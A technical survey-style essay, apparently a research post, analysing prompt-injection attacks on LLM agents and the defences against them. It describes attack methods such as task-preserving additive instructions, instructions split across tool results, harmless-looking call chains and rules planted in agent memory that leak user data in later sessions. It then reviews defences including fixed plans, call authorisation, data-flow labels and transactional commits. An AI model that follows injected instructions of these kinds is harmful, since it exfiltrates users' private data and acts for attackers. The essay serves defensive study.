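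| Outcome | Step by step | Batch | Harm if the last step matters most | Harm if the first step does the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attack never starts | 40% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| The agent stops after step one | 18% | 0% | 1 | 10 |
| The agent stops after step two | 21% | 0% | 2 | 10 |
| The agent finishes | 21% | 40% | 10 | 10 |

The expected harm is the sum of each outcome's probability times its harm. With the first set of weights:

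Step by step: 0.18 × 1 + 0.21 × 2 + 0.21 × 10 = 2.7

Batch: 0.40 × 10 = 4.0

With the second set, any attack that starts does the full harm:

Step by step: 0.60 × 10 = 6.0

Batch: 0.40 × 10 = 4.0

Each agent behaves the same way in both cases, but the safer design changes. If *h* is the average harm of a half-completed attack, the step-by-step agent's expected harm is 0.39*h* + 2.1, which equals the other agent's 4.0 when *h* is about 4.9. The step-by-step agent is safer as long as a half-completed attack does less than about half the harm of a finished one.

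The same calculation applies to real results. In Arora and colleagues' test with requests for harmful code, the LangGraph team with an orchestrator finished 52.8% of attacks and left 34.9% unfinished, while the single agent finished 62.5% and left 9.9% unfinished. The team did less harm overall only if an unfinished attack did less than (62.5 − 52.8) / (34.9 − 9.9), or 39%, of the harm of a finished one. The researchers didn't measure harm, so we can't tell from their figures which design was safer. A developer who knows what an agent can delete, reveal or spend can better judge how much weight to give an unfinished attack.

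### Does incompetence protect the user?

These comparisons depend on agents continuing to stop partway, but many stop only because they aren't capable of finishing the attack, which *WASP* called "security by incompetence". *AgentDojo* reported in 2024 that models that did poorly on users' tasks often failed at the attacker's goal too, even when the injection had worked.

But this protection can weaken quickly when an attack is repeated. Of the eight agents that Li and colleagues attacked, only the one running Magistral-Small ended with an attack success rate below 90%. It rarely refused, and the researchers attributed its lower rate to a lack of ability. Attacks on it succeeded in 46.2% of cases on the first attempt and 77.8% by the third.

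An agent too incompetent to finish an attack is also a poor assistant. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen and colleagues found concrete effects of an attack in 7.5% of runs with GPT-3.5-Turbo, while their judge considered the agent compromised in 16.8%. For GPT-5 the figures were 25.8% and 26.3%. The wider gap for GPT-3.5-Turbo fits the idea that it started attacks it couldn't finish, though errors in both measures also affect the gap. By the judge's count, GPT-3.5-Turbo completed only 17.5% of users' tasks when nobody was attacking it, compared with 92.5% for GPT-5. Few users would accept an agent that much less useful just because it finishes fewer attacks.

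More capable models don't necessarily start more attacks. Across 16 of the models in *INFUSE*, scores on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning were only weakly related to the attack success rate (correlation −0.28). When there was no attack, GPT-5.4 completed as many users' tasks as GPT-5, but the judge found GPT-5.4 compromised less than half as often. The relationship was also weak in the public competition, where attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

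In the chain model, training against injections can lower the chance that an agent takes the first step, while greater skill raises the chance that it completes the later steps. Both changes make partial compliance rarer. An agent that starts and no longer makes mistakes will finish the attack unless it stops complying or a control stops it.

### Attacks with no halfway point

An attacker who expects agents to fail at long tasks can choose a shorter one. Suppose the user asks an agent to email a report to their supervisor, and an injected instruction tells it to copy the attacker. The agent makes the call it would have made anyway, with one extra recipient. There is no intermediate step at which the agent could stop, and the supervisor receives the report as expected. Chang and colleagues use a similar example of what they call a task-preserving attack, in which the user's task still succeeds.

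Some current security tests already use short goals. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test by Gray Swan, the company that ran the public competition. Gray Swan took 85 records of agents working on coding and personal tasks and gave each an attack goal that the agent could achieve in one turn. In such a test, an agent's tendency to lose its way over many turns would do little to stop the attack.

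Injected instructions also seem to work better when they add to the user's task than when they replace it. In a preliminary test, 16 models received a tool result containing a short instruction. They complied in 88.5% of trials when the instruction was to include a certain string of characters in the answer, but in only 34.4% when it was to ignore the user's question and reply with just the string. Both versions were calmly worded, with 96 trials each.

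The test probably exaggerates the danger of additive requests. Printing a meaningless string harms nobody, and the test counted a trial as compliance whenever the string appeared without a warning, which is almost exactly what the additive instruction called for. The same researcher also tested a real action, using an instruction hidden in a customer's support ticket to issue a refund. Twelve of the 16 models issued the refund at least once, but overall they did so in only 23.6% of 144 trials.

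Larger experiments suggest the same. Nguyen and colleagues concluded from the records of GPT-5's runs that it often treated injected instructions as necessary preparation and carried them out alongside the user's task. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who judged the agent by its results would usually have seen nothing wrong.

Chang and colleagues rewrote 40 test cases from AgentDojo so that the injected instruction stayed on the user's topic, applied only under a stated condition, and changed the content of a tool call or answer instead of adding an action. None of the original attacks worked on GPT-5.6-Luna, but seven of the rewritten ones (17.5%) did. That is a small number, and because the rewriting changed three properties at once, the result doesn't show which one mattered.

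### Harmless steps and split instructions

Attackers can also keep a long attack but make each step look innocent. For *STAC*, Li and colleagues built 483 attacks of two to six tool calls, with every call but the last harmless by itself. The final call succeeded in 91.2% of cases on average across the eight agents.

The researchers wrote the earlier requests and calls into the conversation history, so the agent under test had only to take the last step. In the chain model, the 91.2% figure therefore estimates only the last factor, after up to three attempts, not the chance of completing the whole chain. It suggests that an agent with a plausible history seldom stops before the last step. On 390 of the cases, the attack succeeded 95.1% of the time with the invented history and 72.8% without it.

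The attacker also spoke to the agent directly, as a user would, and knew in detail which tools and data it had. Li and colleagues left testing injected instructions for future work. When they attacked GPT-4.1 through real tools and the attacker had to discover the data for itself, the success rate was 35.5%. All eight models are now old, but the method also worked on a somewhat newer one. In *AgentLAB*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked Claude Sonnet 4.5 with chains of harmless calls and succeeded in 73.3% of cases.

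Jiang and colleagues also compared injecting instructions in a single message with spreading the attack over several tool results. Spreading the attack raised the success rate from 2.1% to 21.5% for GPT-5.1 and from 62.5% to 79.9% for GPT-4o, but only from 41.0% to 43.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack of both kinds. The single message was a standard text, while the longer attack adapted to the agent's responses, so adaptation may explain part of the increase.

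An attacker can also split the instruction itself. In *Divide and Inject* (2026), Lee, Wei and colleagues divided each instruction into two incomplete pieces that the agent had to combine. Across seven models, these attacks succeeded in 61.4% of cases, compared with 32.8% when the same automated search refined a complete instruction. When the pieces were in separate tool results, the rate was between 40.7% and 47.6%, depending on how much other text surrounded them. Attacks on GPT-5.6-Luna succeeded in only 8.6% of cases when the pieces arrived together and in none when they arrived separately.

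Splitting an instruction across two texts can help an attacker because a filter that checks each text separately may find nothing wrong with either piece. The agent must still take the same number of actions, but it also has to read both pieces, so the attack can fail if it reads only one. When Lee and colleagues removed one piece from attacks that had worked on four of the models, the success rate fell to between 0% and 29.3%, depending on the model, the application and the piece.

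### Attacks that finish in a later session

Many agents save notes in a memory that they reread in later sessions. An attacker can exploit this by injecting an instruction to save a rule, such as to invite a certain address whenever the agent creates a calendar event. At the end of the first session, the agent has stored the rule but leaked nothing. An experimenter who stopped there would record partial compliance, although the attack might not have finished.

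In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) tested such rules in Claude Code and OpenClaw with three DeepSeek and Qwen models. The agents stored the rule in 66.9% of trials in Claude Code and 73.7% in OpenClaw. In a new session, they leaked private information in 81.7% of trials in Claude Code and 55.5% in OpenClaw.

The first session alone can understate an attack's harm. Claude Code running Qwen3-Max leaked information immediately in only 6.4% of trials, but in 70.0% of the later sessions. Those later sessions appear to have started with the injected rule already in memory. The agent stored the rule in 61.7% of trials, so if they did start that way, about 43% of the original attacks (70.0% of 61.7%) would eventually have caused a leak.

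Some rules weakened over time. After five harmless tasks, the leak rate for web forms in Claude Code had fallen from 86.7% to 50.0%, but the rate for calendar events had barely changed. Reminding the agent not to save rules from outside sources, and to ask before acting on stored ones, made it much less likely to save the rule when the attack arrived in a PDF or an image. Once the rule was in memory, the reminder did almost nothing, and the leak rate for calendar events was still 96.7% in both products.

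Other attacks take effect only when the user mentions something valuable. In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) used one email to plant an instruction in an email assistant's memory. When the user later discussed a subject such as tax or health, the instruction made the assistant send the user's message to the attacker. After 100 ordinary sessions, these attacks still succeeded in up to 100% of cases with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 85% with GPT-5-mini.

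The user may complete the attack without knowing it. In a case that Chang and colleagues describe, Microsoft 365 Copilot summarised a document and, following an instruction hidden in it, asked whether the summary was helpful. The user's answer caused Copilot to store a malicious instruction in its memory.

A model that resists ordinary injections may not resist attacks that rely on false memories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never gave in to the spread-out injections in *AgentLAB*, but it did what the attacker wanted in 38.8% of the false-memory cases. A session that ends without harm is therefore weak evidence of safety unless somebody has checked what the agent saved.

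### What a higher cost is worth

Partial compliance may still be useful if it makes attacks harder, even though attackers can get around it. Someone who must find a one-step goal, split an instruction or wait for a later session needs more skill and time than someone who can paste in a blunt command. Lee and colleagues needed up to 129 runs of the target agent to develop each attack. When they fixed the pieces in advance instead of refining them through these runs, the success rate was only 5.1%.

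Needing more attempts doesn't stop a patient attacker, though. The prompt that best defended against *STAC* on the first attempt told the agent to weigh harms and benefits before each tool call. It cut the attack's success rate against GPT-4.1 from 87.4% to 58.6%, but by the third attempt the rate had risen to 86.7%, compared with 93.4% without the prompt. In the public competition, contestants needed about 31 attempts per success on average, and about 200 against Claude Opus 4.5. Their successes kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that they were running out of working attacks.

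What matters is whether failed attempts have consequences. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the defender notices a failed attempt with probability *d* and then shuts the attacker out. If the attempts are independent and the attacker keeps trying, then:

*P*(attacker succeeds before being shut out) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

The table uses the lowest and highest success rates from the competition with invented chances of detection.

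| Success rate per attempt | No failures noticed | 1% of failures noticed | 5% of failures noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% | 33% | 9% |
| 8.5% | 100% | 90% | 65% |

Even a very resistant agent only delays the attacker if nobody notices the failed attacks, but with some detection the same resistance can prevent most attacks. A half-completed attack helps with detection because an agent that opens a protected file and then stops has left evidence that software can look for.

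Attackers can avoid some of this risk by practising on their own copy of the agent, where the defender can't see the failures, and then using only the attack that works. This is easier against a widely sold product than against a company's private system, whose tools and data the attacker has to guess. An agent's tendency to stop early can therefore delay an attack and give the developer a chance to raise an alarm, but it isn't a reason to give the agent access to anything more dangerous.

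## Which designs prevent the harm instead of changing its form?

When an agent stops partway through an attack, the user is relying on the model's judgement or its mistakes. A design protects the user more reliably if it limits the harm even when the model obeys the attacker completely. Developers can finalize the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, check each call as the agent makes it, or hold back all the effects of a task until software has inspected the whole run.

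### Fixing the plan first

In a plan-then-execute design, a model writes the whole plan from the user's request, and an executor then carries out the steps. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) explains how to build such agents in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, so a developer can get the design's protection against injected instructions in any of the three.

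For the poisoned report, the plan would be to open it, summarise it and show the user the summary. No model chooses tools after the attacker's text arrives, so the text can't add a step that reads the secret file or sends a message, and the attack fails before its first step. An agent that plans in batches lacks this protection because it plans new batches after reading outside text.

A planner usually reads the descriptions of its tools. An attacker can also hide instructions there, and simple scanning misses many of them. Li, Mallick and colleagues, in *ACE*, therefore keep the descriptions away from the planner. A model first writes a short program from the user's request alone, using imaginary tools such as a document loader and a text summariser. A second model then matches each imaginary tool to an installed one. It judges each possible match separately, so a hostile description may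 get its own tool chosen but can't make the model leave out a competing tool.

Li and colleagues ran ACE on 1,054 cases from InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in tool results, and the tool the attacker wanted never ran. In 2,000 trials from another test set, the attacker's tool ran three times, each time because it suited the user's task. The tool needed for the user's task ran in about 60% to 85% of the InjecAgent cases, depending on the model. This measures usefulness only roughly, because the tools were simulated and the test didn't check their outputs.

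Web agents are harder to plan for because a click at the same spot can open a product on one page and buy it on another. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose giving agents a set of named operations for each website, such as fetching reviews or adding an item to the cart. A model would "compile" the user's request into a program of these operations, which would then run unchanged.

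Researchers examined 860 tasks from WebArena, a set of tests on simulated websites, and judged that a program written in advance could do all of them. For 699 tasks (81%), the program would need no language model while it ran. The other 161 would need one to interpret text, for example to decide whether a review is negative, but that model would have no tools and could only return a value.

Six people reached these figures by reading the tasks, without running an agent. They also assumed that every site offers a complete and trustworthy set of operations, which is far from true today. The existing interface of WebArena's forum supports only 33% of its 129 tasks.

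Building the missing interfaces could also give attackers a new way to inject instructions. If a model writes the operations after reading live pages, a planted comment could make the model add a hidden request to an operation that appears only to fetch reviews. Every later program that used the operation would then send that request, even though the planner never read the comment.

### Values the attacker can still change

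Hostile text can't add an action to a fixed plan, but it can change the data that a permitted action uses. If the user had asked the agent to email the summary to a director, the agent would send one email to the right person, but the email could contain the attacker's words. Del Rosario and colleagues give a similar example, in which text planted in a company report turns an email to the chief executive into a phishing message.

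Piet and colleagues call this outcome manipulation. They consider the damage limited because the attacker can't make the program do anything outside its plan. But sometimes the plan already includes the action the attacker wants. In one of their examples, an agent's task is to approve a code change, and a language model checks whether the code is valid. If planted text gets that model to answer yes, the agent approves the attacker's code without departing from the plan.

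*IPIGUARD* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks at cases where the user and the attacker need the same tool. Its system, IPIGuard, plans a graph of tool calls and leaves some arguments blank until earlier calls return. In one example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill for 98.70, and the bill contains an instruction to send 1,000 to another account. The graph includes one payment, and the agent must fill in its amount and recipient after reading the bill.

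Before the model fills in the details of a payment, IPIGuard prompts it to make a separate call for any instruction it finds in the text of the bill. The software never runs that call, but returns a fake confirmation. The model then treats the attacker's request as finished and takes the details of the real payment from the bill. This relies on the model to recognise the attacker's text as an instruction. If the attacker could replace the account number printed on the bill, there would be no instruction to put in a separate call.

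The table gives results for GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo, using the most successful of four published attacks:

| Version | Users' tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 68.0% | 27.2% |
| Fixed plan only | 52.6% | 3.2% |
| Fixed plan with extra reading allowed | 65.0% | 4.8% |
| Fixed plan with fake calls | 51.6% | 0.3% |
| Full IPIGuard | 69.1% | 0.6% |

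The fixed plan accounts for most of the fall in successful attacks, but it reduced task completion by about 15 percentage points. Allowing extra reading recovered most of that loss. In the paper's main comparison, the full system completed 67.0% of the 97 tasks, and its total differed from the undefended agent's by only two tasks. It used about 2.4 times as many tokens and took about twice as long. The attacks were fixed texts that didn't adapt to the defence, and the model is old, so these rates may not hold against an attacker who knows how IPIGuard works.

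### Letting the plan change

A fixed plan fails when the agent needs a tool call the planner couldn't foresee. In one of An and colleagues' examples, the agent has to collect employees' hobbies from a manager's inbox, and one employee has written only that hers is on her blog. The plan doesn't include opening the blog. IPIGuard therefore lets the agent add calls during the run if they only read information. A call that changes something, such as a payment, must already be in the plan.

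This exception weakens the protection in the poisoned-report example. IPIGuard could allow the agent to open the secret file, because that only reads information, and the agent would then comply partly. It couldn't email the secret, because the plan contains no email. But fetching a web page also counts as reading, and the requested address can carry data to whoever runs the site. Visits to an attacker's website are therefore harmless only if the agent has nothing private to put in the request, although An and colleagues say that such visits have no real-world impact.

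Some agents write a new plan when a step fails. If the model reads tool results before it replans, the attacker's text can influence which tools it chooses, just as in a step-by-step agent. The attacker might also trigger the replanning with text that looks like an error message.

The same gap can occur without replanning. Del Rosario and colleagues describe agents in which a sub-agent carries out each part of the plan step by step and chooses its own tool calls. They recommend giving the sub-agent only the tool that the current step needs. A sub-agent assigned to read the report would then have no email tool, but it might still open the wrong file.

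An agent can't make a useful plan in advance for some requests. Piet and colleagues mention a user who asks an agent to read their emails and complete all the action items. None of the WebArena tasks were like this, but it may be most of what people ask of an assistant that manages their inbox. An and colleagues advise users not to give such instructions, because an attacker's request then looks just like the work the user wanted.

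### When harmless steps break a rule together

Fixing the plan in advance doesn't help if the plan itself is harmful. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues tested this in *Semantic Intent Fragmentation* with 14 routine-sounding business requests. In one, the user wanted customer account data synchronised to an online dashboard so board members could see it on their own devices. The planner split the job into extracting the records, reformatting them and publishing them. Each step passed every safety classifier, but together the steps would publish personal data outside the company without the required approval.

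Ten of the 14 requests (71%) led to plans that broke company policy in this way. The user's own request was the attack, so there was no injected text. A language model wrote the requests to sound legitimate but cause harm through the combination of steps. The 71% is a success rate for deliberate attacks and is weak evidence of how often ordinary requests produce bad plans. With only 14 cases, its 95% confidence interval is also wide, from about 45% to 88%.

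A check of the whole plan, combining a language model's verdict with fixed rules about data, caught all ten confirmed attacks and raised no false alarms on eight harmless plans. The detection result is partly true by definition, because a plan counted as a confirmed attack only if the same language model had called it unsafe. The false-alarm result is more informative, but with eight plans the true rate could still be around 30%.

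The argument doesn't depend on these numbers. A classifier whose only input is a request to reformat some records can't detect that the records are private or that a later step will publish them. Improving the classifier won't help unless it receives that information.

### Authorising each call

When an agent has to choose its actions as it goes, software can still check each call before it runs. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested this on OpenClaw, running on a real server with test accounts for email and chat and a small cryptocurrency wallet. Without the added defence, 10.7% to 29.6% of their 169 attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Instructions posted in a group chat worked every time.

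The defence filtered the text that reached the model, then allowed each proposed call, blocked it or sent it to a person for review. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it intercepted every attack that would otherwise have reached its goal. Zhao and colleagues tailored the defence to these attacks and warn that it isn't a general protection. Some interceptions depended on a reviewer, so they would prevent harm only if the reviewer refused. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment didn't refuse.

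On harmless work, the defence interrupted 1.00% of 899 calls. Longer tasks are more likely to be interrupted at least once. If interruptions occurred at random, this would happen in about 18% of runs of a 20-call task and about 63% of runs of a 100-call task. Interruptions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would lower these figures for most tasks and raise them for a few.

In the poisoned-report example, a check on the recipient would stop the email if the attacker's address wasn't on an approved list. If the attacker could read an approved destination, such as a shared document, the check would have to examine the content instead. A filter that searched for the secret would miss it because the agent has encoded it.

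### Tracking where data came from

Data-flow tracking deals with the encoding by labeling the data. When the agent opens the secret file, the software labels the contents as secret, and anything computed from them gets the same label.

ACE applies such labels to the whole plan before it runs. In its notation, *x* ⊑ *y* means that data with label *x* may flow to a place with label *y*. When a step combines data labelled *x* and *y*, the result gets the label *x* ⊔ *y*, the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. Encoding the secret with a public method gives:

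secret ⊔ public = secret

If the email tool is cleared only for public data, the plan would need secret ⊑ public, which is false, so ACE rejects it. In the paper's example, ACE rejects a plan that loads bank details and emails them through a tool without clearance for financial data. ACE allows only simple kinds of loops in plans to keep this analysis manageable.

Tracking is harder when a model chooses tool calls during the run. Once the secret is in the model's context, anything the model writes might depend on it. If the software labelled all later output as secret, it would also restrict the harmless summary. If it labelled only data passed directly between tools, the model could retype the secret in a message without the label.

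Having a separate model read the untrusted text can reduce the problem. Del Rosario and colleagues describe a model that has no other job and must return its findings in a strict format, while the main model never sees the original text. A format that permits only a date or an amount leaves little room for an instruction, though the attacker can still supply a false value.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason why checks on single calls fall short. A check sees only part of a run's history. If a harmful run and a harmless one look the same in that part, the check can't reliably decide which to allow. For example, a check may see only an address and some encoded text. Sending that text could be part of the user's task or the last step of a theft, and only the earlier steps show which.

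The researchers tested this with 45 workflows that each contained a risky effect, such as sending out data derived from a secret or deleting many files. Defences modelled on existing approaches stopped 14 before the harm, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26. The researchers adapted these defences themselves, so the figures don't measure how well any particular product would have done.

### Holding back every effect

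Their system, Cordon, treats the user's whole task as one transaction. It makes changes to files in a shadow copy and puts outgoing messages in an outbox. At the end, it inspects the complete run, including which data influenced which action, and then either releases everything or discards it. The poisoned-report attack would go like this:

| Attacker's step | During the run | If the inspection fails |
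|---|---|---|
| Read the secret | The model receives it, and Cordon records it as secret | The model has already seen it |
| Encode it | Cordon records that the result came from the secret | The encoded copy stays inside the task |
| Send it | The message waits in the outbox | Cordon cancels the message |

Chen and colleagues write the rule for committing a transaction *T* as:

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *Cₜ*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

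*Cₜ* stands for the user's current intent, the agent's authority and what the policy permits. *E* is the set of outside effects, which must still be pending, and *W* and *D* are the local writes and deletions, which Cordon must still be able to undo. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) gives a similar definition. A task commits only if it meets the required conditions, and otherwise the system reverses the task's effects or compensates for them.

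This is the all-or-nothing sense of "atomic", and the only one that can turn partial compliance into none.

However, atomicity isn't enough without the inspection. Suppose a hijacked agent deletes a project for the attacker, then stops following the attack and finishes the user's task. A system that committed everything would commit the deletion too. The transaction delays the deletion until the inspection, but the deletion will still go through unless the inspection flags it as something the user didn't want.

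In the earlier comparison with invented numbers, expected harm ranged from 2.7 to 6.0. If an inspection caught 90% of attacked runs and reading the secret did no harm by itself, expected harm would fall to between 0.27 and 0.6. The quality of the inspection would then matter much more than the choice between the two ways of planning.

Cordon stopped the risky effect in all 45 workflows, which is a strong result for the idea. But in tests of this kind, the rules that Cordon enforces also define what counts as a violation, so the result mainly shows that Cordon applies its rules correctly. It is weak evidence about unfamiliar attacks, because an attack that no rule covers would pass the inspection.

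Any drop in completed tasks with Cordon was too small to detect. On samples from two standard benchmarks without attacks, the agent completed 90.0% of tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it on one, and 100% with and without it on the other. People may still have many requests to approve or reject. The 45 risky workflows produced between 36 and 45 approval requests, depending on whether the test approved or rejected them. When it approved them all, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6. Because these workflows were designed to be risky, the request counts don't show how often Cordon would interrupt ordinary work.

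Undoing local changes took a median of about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could resume its work in all 15 trials. The ordinary restore command in Git, the version control system most programmers use, left a median of 73 unwanted differences because it doesn't touch files that Git doesn't track. A developer who relies on Git to clean up after a hijacked agent may miss some of what the agent did.

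### Effects that nobody can take back

Once Cordon has released an email, a payment or a public post, it can only compensate, for example by asking for a refund or sending a correction. Its protection therefore depends on inspecting each action correctly before release.

Waiting until the end also isn't always possible. If the agent needs a supplier's price before it can place an order, it has to send the question before the task is finished. The developer then has to split the task into several transactions. An attacker's steps could take effect in one and fail in the next, which is partial compliance again. Even within one transaction, the mail server might accept the first of two approved messages and reject the second.

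Cordon can't undo the agent's reading of the secret either, but the framework could end the session and discard the context so that a later injected instruction couldn't make the agent send the secret. Denying the agent access to the file would still be safer.

*Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) uses transactions differently, treating everything a model writes as a proposal until a fixed program admits it under a declared set of rules. In one example, a model reschedules a family's Thanksgiving journeys after the father's flight is delayed. The new schedule looks valid, but the program rejects it because it leaves out collecting the grandmother, which the family had already committed to do. The system sends messages and takes other outside actions only after it has recorded the decision.

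The program accepts or rejects a proposal based only on its content, not on who made it, so a hijacked model has no more authority than an honest one. In one test, two versions without this separation each committed 35 invalid changes, while the full system committed none and still accepted the five valid ones. Real language models also submitted 80 proposals, and the system committed no invalid changes. However, the tests covered faulty plans and repairs, not injected text.

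Chang and Geng prove that the system commits nothing that violates its rules, but they state that it can't detect a hazard the rules omit. Rules about travel times and family commitments would not stop an email containing an encoded secret. The system also admits steps separately, so an attack whose first step satisfied the rules could do some harm before the system rejected the second. To rule out partial compliance, the developer would have to make the whole task commit as a single unit, as in Cordon.

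### Can an orchestration layer refuse an action?

Part of the case for Faramesh, a system for authorising agents' actions, is that orchestration layers can't refuse an action. That is true of some agents, where the orchestration layer only arranges calls and the executor runs whatever it receives, but not of every framework. LangChain can pause a call for approval, and the applications that Lazer and colleagues built on three frameworks rejected file paths outside the permitted folder.

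A framework's refusal protects the user only if the developer has turned it on and the agent can't perform the action another way. Wang's software, for example, didn't act on safety warnings by default, and Codex's sandbox doesn't cover tools on MCP servers.

Chang and Geng's proofs explicitly assume the same condition, that no component can commit a change except through the program that checks it. They don't claim to have verified this for all of their code. Cordon either rejects tools that it can't supervise or records that they fall outside its protection, and the record alone doesn't prevent harm. A separate authorisation layer has to meet the same condition, so moving the check out of the framework helps only if doing so closes routes that the framework left open.

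### Will some injections always work?

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that no fixed policy can stop every attack without blocking some legitimate actions. In one example, an email asks an agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting and may leave. Confirming serves the user if this is true, but an attacker could invent the client and send an email with the same wording.

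The formal argument considers two situations that look identical to the agent, even after it has checked everything it can. The action is appropriate in only one of them, but the agent can't tell which, so it must act with the same probability *p* in both. It then wrongly refuses the legitimate request with probability 1 − *p* and carries out the attack with probability *p*. The two error rates add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other.

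The argument assumes that such a pair of situations exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem doesn't prove this, because whether a pair exists depends on what the agent can verify in a particular application. For example, a digital signature could show who sent the email, and a company's records could show whether the client exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian predict that the ambiguity will become more common as agents become more autonomous, but this doesn't follow from the theorem.

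A fixed plan avoids the dilemma for many tasks by setting *p* to zero for every action outside the plan. The user loses nothing in the poisoned-report example, where they asked only for a summary, but loses a great deal when they want the agent to act on what it reads, as with the inbox full of action items. The theorem still holds for designs that fix a plan. They accept one of its two errors, which rarely matters for well-defined tasks.

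The dilemma also applies to call checks and transactions, because a rule can't distinguish two situations that look the same in the data. A transaction resolves some of these cases by letting the software check more of the run before deciding. Asking the user can resolve others, but only if the user knows something the agent doesn't and reads the request carefully.

For the cases that remain ambiguous, the developer has to weigh the harm of acting on an attack against the loss from refusing a legitimate request. Suppose a share *a* of these cases are attacks, a legitimate action is worth *B* to the user, and an attack does harm *L*. Always acting is better than always refusing only if (1 − *a*)*B* > *aL*. If one case in 1,000 is an attack, the agent should act only when the harm from an attack would be less than 999 times the value of the action. Confirming a meeting probably meets that condition,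 but sending a password to an unfamiliar address almost certainly doesn't.
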